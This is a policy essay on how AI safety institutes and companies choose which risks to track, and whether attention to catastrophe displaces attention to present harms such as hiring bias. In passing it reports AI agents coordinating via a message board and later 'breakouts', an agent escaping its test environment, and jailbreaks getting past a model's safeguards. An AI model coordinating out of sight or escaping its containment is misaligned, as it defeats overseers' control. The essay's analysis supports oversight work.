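The institutes' defenders argue that other bodies already have legal powers over discrimination, privacy and fraud, so a new institute should concentrate on what nobody else covers. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, makes much of the same argument. It holds that regulators who know a sector are best placed to deal with AI there, and that the public-safety risks of the most advanced models are a critical gap. It also advises against turning the UK's AI safety institute into a regulator, because the institute would lose the trust it needs as an independent technical body.

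This is a real division of labour only if the other bodies have the authority, staff and access to AI systems they need to do their share. Britain does fairly well on authority. Tribunals can hear discrimination claims whether a person or a program rejected the applicant, and Ofcom can fine companies. The United States does worse. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal results without proof of intent, as most complaints about hiring software would. Private lawsuits continue, and a month later a federal judge in California let a man who accuses the software firm Workday of screening out older applicants pursue his claim on behalf of others like him.

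Staff are a bigger problem. The Tony Blair Institute found that many British regulators lacked the money, powers and technical skill to deal with AI, and that education technology had no regulator at all. The government had allocated £10 million to build up regulators' abilities, against £400 million for the AI Safety Institute until the end of the decade. This 40-to-1 ratio exaggerates the difference, because regulators also have their own budgets, and the figures date from September 2024. Still, if the government had meant the AI Safety Institute and the regulators to divide the work, it would probably have spent more on the regulators.

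The institute often tests AI models before the public can use them, while regulators tend to examine a system only after somebody complains. But Ofcom and the data protection regulator can legally require companies to hand over information, and the institute cannot. Britain has therefore put much of its technical skill in one body and most of its legal power in others. The Tony Blair Institute suggested that the AI institute share its tools and findings with regulators, which would partly combine the two. American courts can also order companies to disclose documents, but they do so late and one case at a time.

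The division-of-labour argument also has trouble explaining the risks that the institutes did take on. Britain had a cyber security centre and a defence laboratory for chemical and biological weapons well before 2023, both with expert staff. If existing responsibility were enough to keep a risk off the institute's list, cyberattacks and these weapons should be off it too. Those agencies may have needed help from people who understand the newest models, but an equality regulator examining a hiring program also needs technical help, and the institute has no team to give it. Existing powers can explain why officials felt able to leave bias to others, but not why they treated hacking differently.

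### Risks that nobody owns

Some risks have no responsible body at all, and here the argument that somebody else is dealing with them fails outright.

Job loss is a familiar risk from AI, but employment ministries mostly help people after they lose work, through benefits and retraining. An employment tribunal can decide whether a firm dismissed a worker fairly, but it has no say over whether or how fast AI should replace an occupation. Although the UK AI Security Institute's societal resilience team plans to study the labour market, it can only report its findings.

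No single public body is clearly responsible for concentration of power. Competition authorities look at prices, choice and mergers, and election regulators look at campaign spending. One company's systems could come to run so much of the civil service that ministers could no longer govern without its cooperation. If the company had never raised a price or donated to a party, neither kind of regulator might have a reason to act. The EU Code mentions concentration of power, but not among its compulsory risks.

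Risks from interactions among many AI systems are perhaps the hardest to assign to a public body, because testers usually examine one model at a time, and each model may behave well alone. Finance faced a similar problem in May 2010, when automated trading programs helped drive American share prices sharply down and back up within about half an hour. No regulator could see the whole market, and officials took almost five months to piece together what had happened from separate records. But they had the power to demand those records from exchanges and trading firms, and they later introduced rules to pause trading when prices move too fast.

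Few other parts of the economy have anyone with that power. When OpenAI's agents organised themselves through a message board in July 2026, outside investigators had trouble reconstructing what happened, even though all the agents belonged to one company. Other AI companies later disclosed similar breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened, and Constantin notes that independent researchers had found some of them first. The White House task force is working on national standards for reporting such incidents, but a company's report would cover only its own agents. To learn how two companies' agents had affected each other, somebody would have to collect both reports and compare them, and neither the British institute's agenda nor the American centre's mandate gives anyone that job.

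## Testable risks and shared lists

An institute that tests one model at a time can more easily find dangers that a single model shows in a laboratory than dangers that depend on how people use it. It therefore has a reason to prioritize the risks it can test, even without alarmed staff or pressure from campaigners. Its choices can then spread, because a body new to the subject will find it easier to adopt an existing list than to write its own.

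### Testing for dangerous chemistry

To test for a dangerous ability, testers need to define it, find tasks that measure it, choose a baseline, and decide what level is too high. DualChem, the set of chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the American centre, meets most of these needs. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), government specialists helped choose the topics, chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. The researchers also tested people with a bachelor's degree in chemistry, who got about 32% of the tasks right by themselves and about 48% with an AI model's help.

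These participants already knew some chemistry, so the result does not show how much AI would help a complete beginner. Answering correctly also does not show that someone could make the chemical. Nobody has set a DualChem score above which a model is too dangerous to release, and Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that such decisions belong to the government. Still, testers can give next year's models the same questions and compare the scores, as long as the questions stay secret and the models cannot learn the answers in advance.

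### Measuring a gap in months

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) has gone further by converting test results into months, a unit that a minister can use. Anyone can download an open-weight model, strip out its safeguards and run it in private, and its developer can never recall it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore estimates how long defenders have before open-weight models match the hacking skills of the best closed models. It compares open and closed models on the same tasks, finds the closed model that did about as well as the open one, and counts the months between their releases.

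One set of 70 tasks ranges from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that usually need ten years' experience in security. On these tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February, a gap of four months. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, including one that requires 32 steps and that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025, just under seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

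The two ranges overlap, and the newer one depends on just two open models, so the narrowing is less certain than it looks from the headline figures. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it comes from tests on only a few simulated networks, none of which had active defenders. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models. In a December 2026 follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, AISI judged that the gap had broadly held.

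Cyber testing also suits an institute because the government already employs people who understand the results. AISI designed its harder simulated networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, which published its own warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in December.

But tests become less useful as models improve. A model first finished the 32-step network in April 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December, two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off had broken into the institute's hardest network in every completed run. In biology, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many test tasks no longer give useful information. An institute therefore has to keep building new tests for the risks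 it already covers, which leaves fewer resources for risks it has never tested.

### Testing a hiring program

Testing a model for discrimination in hiring involves the same steps, but most of the answers lie outside the model.

| Step | Chemical or cyber ability | Discrimination in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Define what to measure | Correct answers, or steps of an attack completed | Unequal treatment of similar people, or unequal pass rates between groups |
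| Find tasks | Specialists write questions or build networks | Real applications, which employers keep private |
| Choose a comparison | People without AI, or older models | The employer's human recruiters, or equal pass rates |
| Set a limit | A level at which novices can do experts' work | Depends on the law and the employer's reasons |
| Reduce the risk | The developer adds safeguards | The employer changes how it uses the program |

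Suppose a model favours applicants who have never taken a break from work. At an engineering firm, 600 men and 400 women apply. The model passes 120 of the men, or 20%, and 56 of the women, or 14%, because more of the women have taken time off to raise children. The women's pass rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the 80% that American regulators adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for when such a difference deserves a closer look. A second firm uses the same model to recruit school leavers. None of them has taken a break from work, so the model passes men and women at the same rate, 20%.

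British law also allows an employer to use a rule that disadvantages women if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The engineering firm might or might not be able to show this. A laboratory with access only to the model could not tell whether either firm had broken the law.

Discrimination can still be measured. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit of pass rates by sex and ethnicity. A laboratory could also submit pairs of applications that are identical except for a man's name on one and a woman's on the other. If the model preferred the men, the fault would lie in the model, and the developer could correct it before release. But no laboratory can produce one score that holds for every employer.

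The same difficulty affects weapons tests, though people mention it less often. Whether a chatbot's advice leads to a poisoning depends on whether somebody wants to poison people, can get the materials, and avoids the police. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), a researcher with long experience in biodefence, examines how far biosecurity tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. Testers accept a model's knowledge of chemistry as a stand-in for the danger of an attack, and they could equally accept the test with swapped names as a stand-in for discrimination. So testability can't be the whole reason that weapons are on the institutes' lists and discrimination is not, and someone must also have decided which stand-ins were good enough.

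Jobs are another exception. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and no model reliably met its standards (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). This is much the same kind of test as DualChem, and an institute could run it for any occupation. Neither test predicts how many people will be harmed, whether by losing their jobs or by being poisoned.

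Loss of control was the vaguest item on the institutes' lists in 2023, but part of it became measurable because somebody paid for tests. ARC Evals and then AISI tested whether models could copy themselves. A risk may therefore look untestable only because nobody has yet funded a test. Fenkell said that Scale could build a benchmark like DualChem for any subject the government cared about, and the government had chosen chemistry.

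### What companies promise to watch for

The companies that build the models publish their own lists of risks in documents called safety frameworks, which describe how a company will look for catastrophic risks, what results would worry it, and what it would do then. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish theirs and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). They also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, which favours risks that a test can measure.

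*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, scores the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Six other companies, including Zhipu AI, the company behind GLM-5.2, had promised a framework but not published one. The total of 18 companies exceeds the original 16 because some signed after the summit.

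| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% each |
| xAI, NVIDIA | 16% each |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a lot by borrowing from one another. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. The reviewers also scored only what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version that came first.

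Other reviewers rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies track between two and four risks, drawn from cyberattack, CBRN, loss of control and manipulation. Most do not explain why they left others out. None scored above 10% for having a way to discover kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet.

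OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk. It must be plausible, measurable, severe, made newly possible by AI, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Biased hiring would probably fail the last criterion, because it builds up slowly and a court can compensate a rejected applicant. So even where a company requires measurability, another criterion may do more to keep discrimination off the list. Cohere, by contrast, cites weak measurement when it rejects self-replication, radiological and nuclear risks, saying that research on them lacks mature methods.

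### Why organisations grow alike

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so similar, even when the similarity does not make them work better. They described three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from other organisations they depend on. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy whoever looks successful when goals are unclear or a technology is poorly understood. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members train together and take the same idea of good practice to each new employer.

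The dates of the lists show where there was something to copy.

| Date | List | Weapons | Cyber | Loss of control | Manipulation | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| May 2023 | Researchers' paper on extreme risks | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| July 2023 | Seven companies' promises to the White House | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
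| October 2023 | President Biden's order, in defining the models of most concern | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| July 2025 | EU Code, compulsory risks | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| September 2025 | California's law on the most advanced AI | yes | yes | yes | – | – |

The May 2023 paper is the earliest of these documents to contain the narrow list, though fears about AI and weapons are older than all of them. Its authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several research institutes. Jade Leung, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were among them, and all three were working with the British taskforce by the end of the year. The paper came out a month before Ian Hogarth took over the taskforce, so a list already existed for a government that wanted dangers to test for.

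Companies had considered bias before leaving it off their lists. OpenAI's March 2023 report covered it, but the framework the company published that December did not. The report described everything OpenAI had examined, while the framework set the conditions under which the company would hold a model back. A company can state a level of weapons knowledge at which it would stop, but it would struggle to name such a level for bias, for the same reasons that make hiring hard to test. Institutes took their lists mostly from documents like the framework.

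Coercive pressure is easiest to see among companies. In Europe, a company that signs the Code must supply a framework covering the four compulsory risks. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, so companies have a reason to promise only what they can measure. No law requires a government to adopt anyone's list, but the British institute depends on companies for access to their models, and companies can more easily agree to tests they already run.

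Mimetic pressure fits the smaller companies and the later institutes, which had to say something about a technology that even its makers understood poorly. Several companies also measure their risks against what competitors do, which Stelling and colleagues fear could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Researchers also copy the companies' choices. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, studied six risks and chose three of them (CBRN, cyber offence and sudden loss of control) because the leading companies already test for them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls nearly the same three its area of consensus. Every paper that selects risks this way makes the selection look better supported without adding evidence that these are the right risks.

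Normative pressure works through people who move between companies and government, and through advisers like SaferAI, which helped one company write its framework and then judged all twelve frameworks. This pressure can widen a list of risks as well as narrow it. In November 2024, Raman and colleagues at Berkeley limited the first draft of their recommendations to misuse of dangerous abilities. They added discrimination and economic disruption after a workshop with people from industry, government and universities, and a new draft of the EU Code.

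### Copying or shared evidence?

The lists might also match because the dangers are real and any competent group that looked would find them. The evidence for cyberattack is now strong. Epoch AI, which is not a government body, estimated in October 2026 that the best open model was six to seven months behind the closed ones, and AISI had a similar figure from different tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's maker, but the American centre had published its own warning about the model's abilities twelve days earlier.

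There is similar evidence from biology. In Scale AI's *LLM Novice Uplift*, a study with Oxford and Berkeley researchers, novices using AI did better than trained experts on several biosecurity tests. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, the leading developers and the two governments' institutes all treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

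These results show how capable the models are, but they don't show that cyberattack should rank above discrimination, because all these groups measured the same few abilities and none ran a comparable test on hiring. Sometimes the institutes share a test. In July 2026 the British and American institutes assessed a Chinese model together, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they used a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Sharing a test makes results comparable and saves money, but if the test has a flaw, both institutes will make the same mistake.

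The dates also suggest that shared evidence was not the original cause. The narrow list existed by mid-2023, while AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026. The people who wrote the list early made a good forecast, but institutes that adopted it in 2024 could not yet know that, so they were mostly trusting the forecasters.

Two bodies that examined the evidence separately might both list biological weapons, but they would be less likely to group the same unlike things together, so a shared grouping of this kind suggests copying. One example is CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), a grouping that comes from military planning and whose parts behave very differently. A germ can spread from person to person, whereas the harm from most chemicals depends on how much somebody makes and releases. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a post on the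 forum LessWrong, mentions this difference. The EU Code treats CBRN as one category, as OpenAI's first framework did. Some companies have since divided it, which suggests that they examined it for themselves. Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, Meta covers only chemical and biological ones, and in April 2025 OpenAI began to track biological and chemical risks apart from nuclear and radiological ones. But OpenAI and Meta still put chemical and biological risks in a single category.

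China's list is a useful comparison because it was written further from the British and American network. As Chin describes it, the Chinese framework separates risks inherent in AI, such as flaws in models and data, from risks in its use, which it divides into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The framework, first published in September 2024, mentions weapons and AI that escapes human control, but in a long list that also includes discrimination. This is roughly what one would expect if evidence or common sense put weapons and loss of control on everyone's list, and copying led Western bodies to put them at the top and leave so much else out.

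Changes over time could separate the two explanations more clearly. Bodies that follow evidence should revise their lists soon after an important finding, whatever other bodies do, while bodies that copy should revise theirs after a prominent body does, even without a finding. The few known changes give mixed evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. The EU's drafters did not follow, and three months later they made manipulation a compulsory risk in the Code. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September 2025, which could be a response to the Code or to its own research. The American centre dropped loss of control after a change of government. This fits neither explanation, since models were getting better at self-replication that year and the British institute kept the risk on its list.

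## Whether attention to catastrophe displaces attention to present harms

OpenAI reported on bias in its models in March 2023 but left bias out of the framework it published nine months later. Many people who work on discrimination, privacy or surveillance see a pattern in decisions like this, and argue that warnings about catastrophe use up attention and money that would otherwise go to addressing harms people already suffer.

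### The distraction argument

Critics usually make the argument in a sentence or two, but it needs four premises:

- Attention to AI's risks is limited.
- Catastrophic risks take a growing share of it.
- What they take comes from present-day harms and not from something else.
- Governments handle present-day harms worse as a result.

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article on the debate. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that dwelling on extinction "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased AI. She made the claim most relevant to governments, writing that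 putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

Müller and Spielkamp give the fullest reasons in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on these risks and on present harms could, in theory, inform each other, but they object to how some people weigh the two. Suppose a project would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, it would save 8,000 lives on average. Counting 100 trillion future people as well, it would save about 100 million, and no project against biased hiring could compete. Müller and Spielkamp therefore argue that the two sides can't simply share the agenda, because "one framework is designed to override the other".

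Critics who think attention to catastrophe displaces attention to present harms also think talk of superintelligence suits AI companies. They argue that the companies keep their profits if the technology stays under control, and that profits won't matter if it doesn't. In their view, the talk costs the companies nothing today, whereas a rule on discrimination or energy use would cost them money.

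The weighing argument is right about some effective altruists, but governments do not obviously reason this way. The British institute's published criteria for choosing risks do not mention future generations, and people can fear an engineered epidemic without considering them. The weighing could still affect governments indirectly, since donors who accept it have paid for researchers and congressional staff. The claim about profits also has a weakness, because companies would lose a great deal if fear of catastrophe led governments to slow AI development, and several seem to lobby with that in mind.

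### How limited attention is

In the standard account of why problems compete, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) treat public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in several "public arenas", such as the news media, and each arena has a "carrying capacity" that limits how many problems it can deal with at once. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, a later article that applies their model to the internet, gives the examples of a newspaper's limited column space, the limited number of hearings a congressional committee can hold, and the limited money a foundation can give away.

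Hilgartner and Bosk also distinguished worry about one's own problems from "surplus compassion", the concern people have left over for problems that affect others. This distinction does not clearly support either side. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI may have little concern left for strangers rejected by a hiring program, but may have just as little for an epidemic that has not happened.

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, tested whether public concern is zero-sum, so that one issue gains only what others lose. He compared American news coverage with opinion polls on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991. The deficit and the war competed for public concern. News of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 drew concern from the deficit to the war. News about the deficit drew it back when the government shut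 down in October, and the later military build-up returned it to the war.

News about the deficit or the war, by contrast, made people more worried about the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about how each would affect the economy. So coverage of one issue can raise concern about another if journalists connect them. But Zhu had only 16 polls and interpolated the weeks between them, and the three issues accounted for only about 40% of the problems people named as the country's most important.

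*Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) supports his general rule with data from a much longer period. It used Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues on the American public's agenda mostly compete, and that the balance between competition and cooperation did not change over that time. Issues that involve material values, such as prosperity and physical safety, were more likely to compete with each other, while issues that involve "postmaterialist" values, such as self-expression and rights, were more likely to help each other. This suggests that weapons and job losses may well compete for the public's concern, while privacy and discrimination may reinforce each other, but none of the polls asked about kinds of AI risk.

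*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as COVID-19 arrived in the United States, Italy and China, people paid more attention to the virus and less to climate change, but did not worry less about climate change. If AI works the same way, people can read less about biased hiring and still think it is terrible.

The premise that attention is limited is therefore well supported. The claim that catastrophe takes a growing share of it is less certain, because attention to catastrophe did not follow the same course in all of Hilgartner and Bosk's arenas. World leaders talked about catastrophe a great deal in late 2023, much less in 2025, and a great deal again by the end of 2026. American newspapers may never have given it much space. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that articles about misinformation made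 up about 21% of AI risk coverage in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, while the category for failures and safety of AI systems, which would normally include loss of control, was among the least covered.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through an online survey platform and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

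Hoes and Gilardi assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions on one topic: existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in how sensational they were.

Afterwards, people in the first study rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed several things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. The third study used all three questions.

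The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level by luck alone. The adjusted p-values correct for this, and effects with values below 0.05 are usually taken seriously.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
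|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
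| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not make people think it was less capable of causing present harms, and in the first study they made people think it was more capable of causing them. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. People rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if the catastrophe is human extinction.

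The only result that should worry a defender of catastrophic-risk campaigns is the fall of 0.42 in the second study. After reading about extinction, participants seemed to think that bias or misinformation would matter less if it happened. The distraction argument predicts this, because almost anything looks minor next to the end of humanity. The fall narrowly missed the threshold. The third study did not reproduce it, and its result, judging by the published p-value, is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

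The gap between the two studies is rather large to be due to chance. The headlines may have affected British and American people differently, since half the people in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American. The third study's averages should also be steadier, because each person rated all the statements, while people in the second study rated only one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome.

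Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. But participants saw only five headlines in a single sitting, while critics are complaining about years of coverage. The questions also let participants rate every harm at 8 out of 10, since a high score for one did not limit the score for another. In Sisco and colleagues' terms, the experiments measured something closer to worry than to attention, and it was attention that COVID-19 took away from climate change.

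### Why institutions might behave differently

In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a University of Zurich press release about the experiments, Hoes says that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" weaken people's concern about today's. The qualifier matters because a government, unlike a survey respondent, can't give more attention to one danger without giving less to another. If a committee has time for 20 hearings a year and gives five more to rogue AI, it has five fewer for everything else. For a similar reason, Zhu thought budgets were the best measure of a government's agenda.

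But "everything else" is a large category, and the distraction argument depends on the loss falling on present-day AI harms in particular. We can measure this with a displacement rate, which is the effort that present harms lose, compared with what they would otherwise have received, divided by the effort that catastrophic risks gain. If a ministry spends an extra £20 million on catastrophic risks, and spending on bias and privacy ends up £5 million lower than it would have been, the rate is 5/20, or 0.25. The other £15 million came from somewhere else, such as industrial subsidies or borrowing. A rate of 1 means that all the added effort was taken from present harms, and a negative rate means that present harms received more effort too.

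Attention to catastrophe probably displaced attention to present harms at a high rate at the Bletchley summit. Of the four round tables on risks, three covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and one covered AI's effects on society, including democracy, fairness and human rights. A two-day meeting has a fixed number of slots, so a slot used for loss of control could not be used for discrimination. The organisers said that they did not mean to minimise wider harms, and that existing international and domestic processes were a better place to address them.

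Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that this choice had consequences. They reviewed 167 papers on the harms of large AI models and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to exploited labour and environmental damage. A substantial number of the papers were about bias. They say that Bletchley and the G7's Hiroshima process, however, mostly discussed safety in a narrow technical sense and speculative catastrophes. They call the difference between what researchers had documented and what governments discussed a "visibility gap". They add that the people AI harms most have little say in how governments deal with it, so few participants in these discussions could point out the gap.

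The review shows that governments had plenty of evidence on present harms available. It does not show that attention to catastrophe led governments to neglect this evidence, because Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not compare agendas before and after 2023. Governments might have ignored exploited labour even if they had never heard of extinction risk.

The funding for Britain's institute probably displaced little spending on present harms, even though it is far larger than the amount the government set aside for regulators' AI skills. The taskforce began as a way to help Britain build and adopt AI, so without the alarm of 2023 its money would more likely have gone to computing or start-ups than to the equality regulator. Few of the researchers it hired would otherwise have worked on discrimination cases. Some displacement through hiring is likely where regulators and the institute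 want the same engineers, because the institute has more to offer them.

Charitable funding shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $110,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year. That November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, much of it on present harms. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so Ford may have planned the August grant before the statement. Still, there is little sign that donors withdrew from work on present harms.

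Legislatures have, if anything, favoured present harms. Congress and Parliament both passed laws against sexual deepfakes in 2025, but neither had passed one on loss of control. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. A year later, he signed a milder law on the most advanced AI.

Efforts against discrimination fared much worse than efforts against deepfakes, but the timing does not fit the distraction argument. Britain told its institute to leave bias alone in February 2025, and President Trump told federal agencies that April to give low priority to cases based on unequal results. Leaders were then paying less attention to catastrophe than at any time since Bletchley. If that attention had been crowding out work on discrimination, the work should have recovered. Instead, the American government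 dropped both bias and loss of control from its centre's work, which suggests a common cause, such as a wish for growth and a dislike of regulation.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, where most of Domínguez Hernández's co-authors worked, is a better example of displacement. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, wrote to the institute that it should make defence and national security its priority, and linked the change to its future public funding. An organisation with a fixed grant has to cut other work to take on more defence work. But fear of AI catastrophe was a small part of what Kyle wanted, so this is displacement by security in general.

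Even where attention shifts to catastrophic risks, present harms are not necessarily handled worse. Specialists deal with most policy problems without much public notice, and a tribunal hears a discrimination claim whether or not a minister is thinking about it. The harms most likely to suffer from a loss of attention are those that need a new law or budget.

### The complement hypothesis

Concern about one AI risk might raise concern about others rather than displace it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues defend this possibility while analysing the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms. They divide that argument into claims that talk of existential risk brings hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, lets companies steer the debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate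 for the future. For each claim, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They think most of the claims fail at least one of these questions. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of doom. Executives have a loud voice, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who used theirs to play risks down. Politicians kept working on present harms. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as weapons.

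Swoboda and colleagues then suggest how attention to catastrophe and attention to present harms could support each other. Existential risk has many possible causes, so people who take it seriously have reason to look at AI broadly. Rules for present systems may also reduce later dangers. For example, a duty to report incidents would cover both a chatbot that encourages self-harm and an agent that escapes its test environment. Zhu's recession result suggests another way attention to catastrophe could help, if reporters who cover rogue AI go on to ask what the same companies' products are doing now.

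Work on present harms could also reduce catastrophic risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's systems could worsen existential risks from other sources, without any superintelligence. Müller and Spielkamp make nearly the same point when they describe how human rights violations might erode democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against serious threats. The two camps agree on more than their dispute suggests, and someone who accepted this argument would want governments to work on present harms even if the only goal were to prevent extinction.

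Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist and that talk of existential risk can distract to some extent. For example, cleaning bias and toxic material out of a model's training data makes sense to someone worried about discrimination but may look useless to someone worried about a system with its own aims. They are not neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter. Their political evidence is also out of date, because Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

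The more basic weakness is that they mostly show attention to present harms holding steady or growing. Interest in everything to do with AI grew after ChatGPT, so attention to present harms could have grown, but less than it would have without the competition. The British institute shows both effects. It was built largely around catastrophic risks and later took on self-harm and images of child abuse, which fits the complement hypothesis, but it also dropped its work on bias.

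### Evidence that would decide it

To measure displacement, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the alarm about catastrophe, and one way is to compare similar countries. Suppose two countries each had 40 officials working on AI discrimination and privacy in 2022. By 2026, the one that founded an AI safety institute had 44 such officials, and the one that didn't had 50. Work on present harms grew in both, but the first country has six fewer officials than the comparison would predict. If its institute employs 120 people, the displacement rate is 6/120, or 0.05, which would be small enough to ignore. If the first country had 56 officials instead, the rate would be negative, which would support the complement hypothesis.

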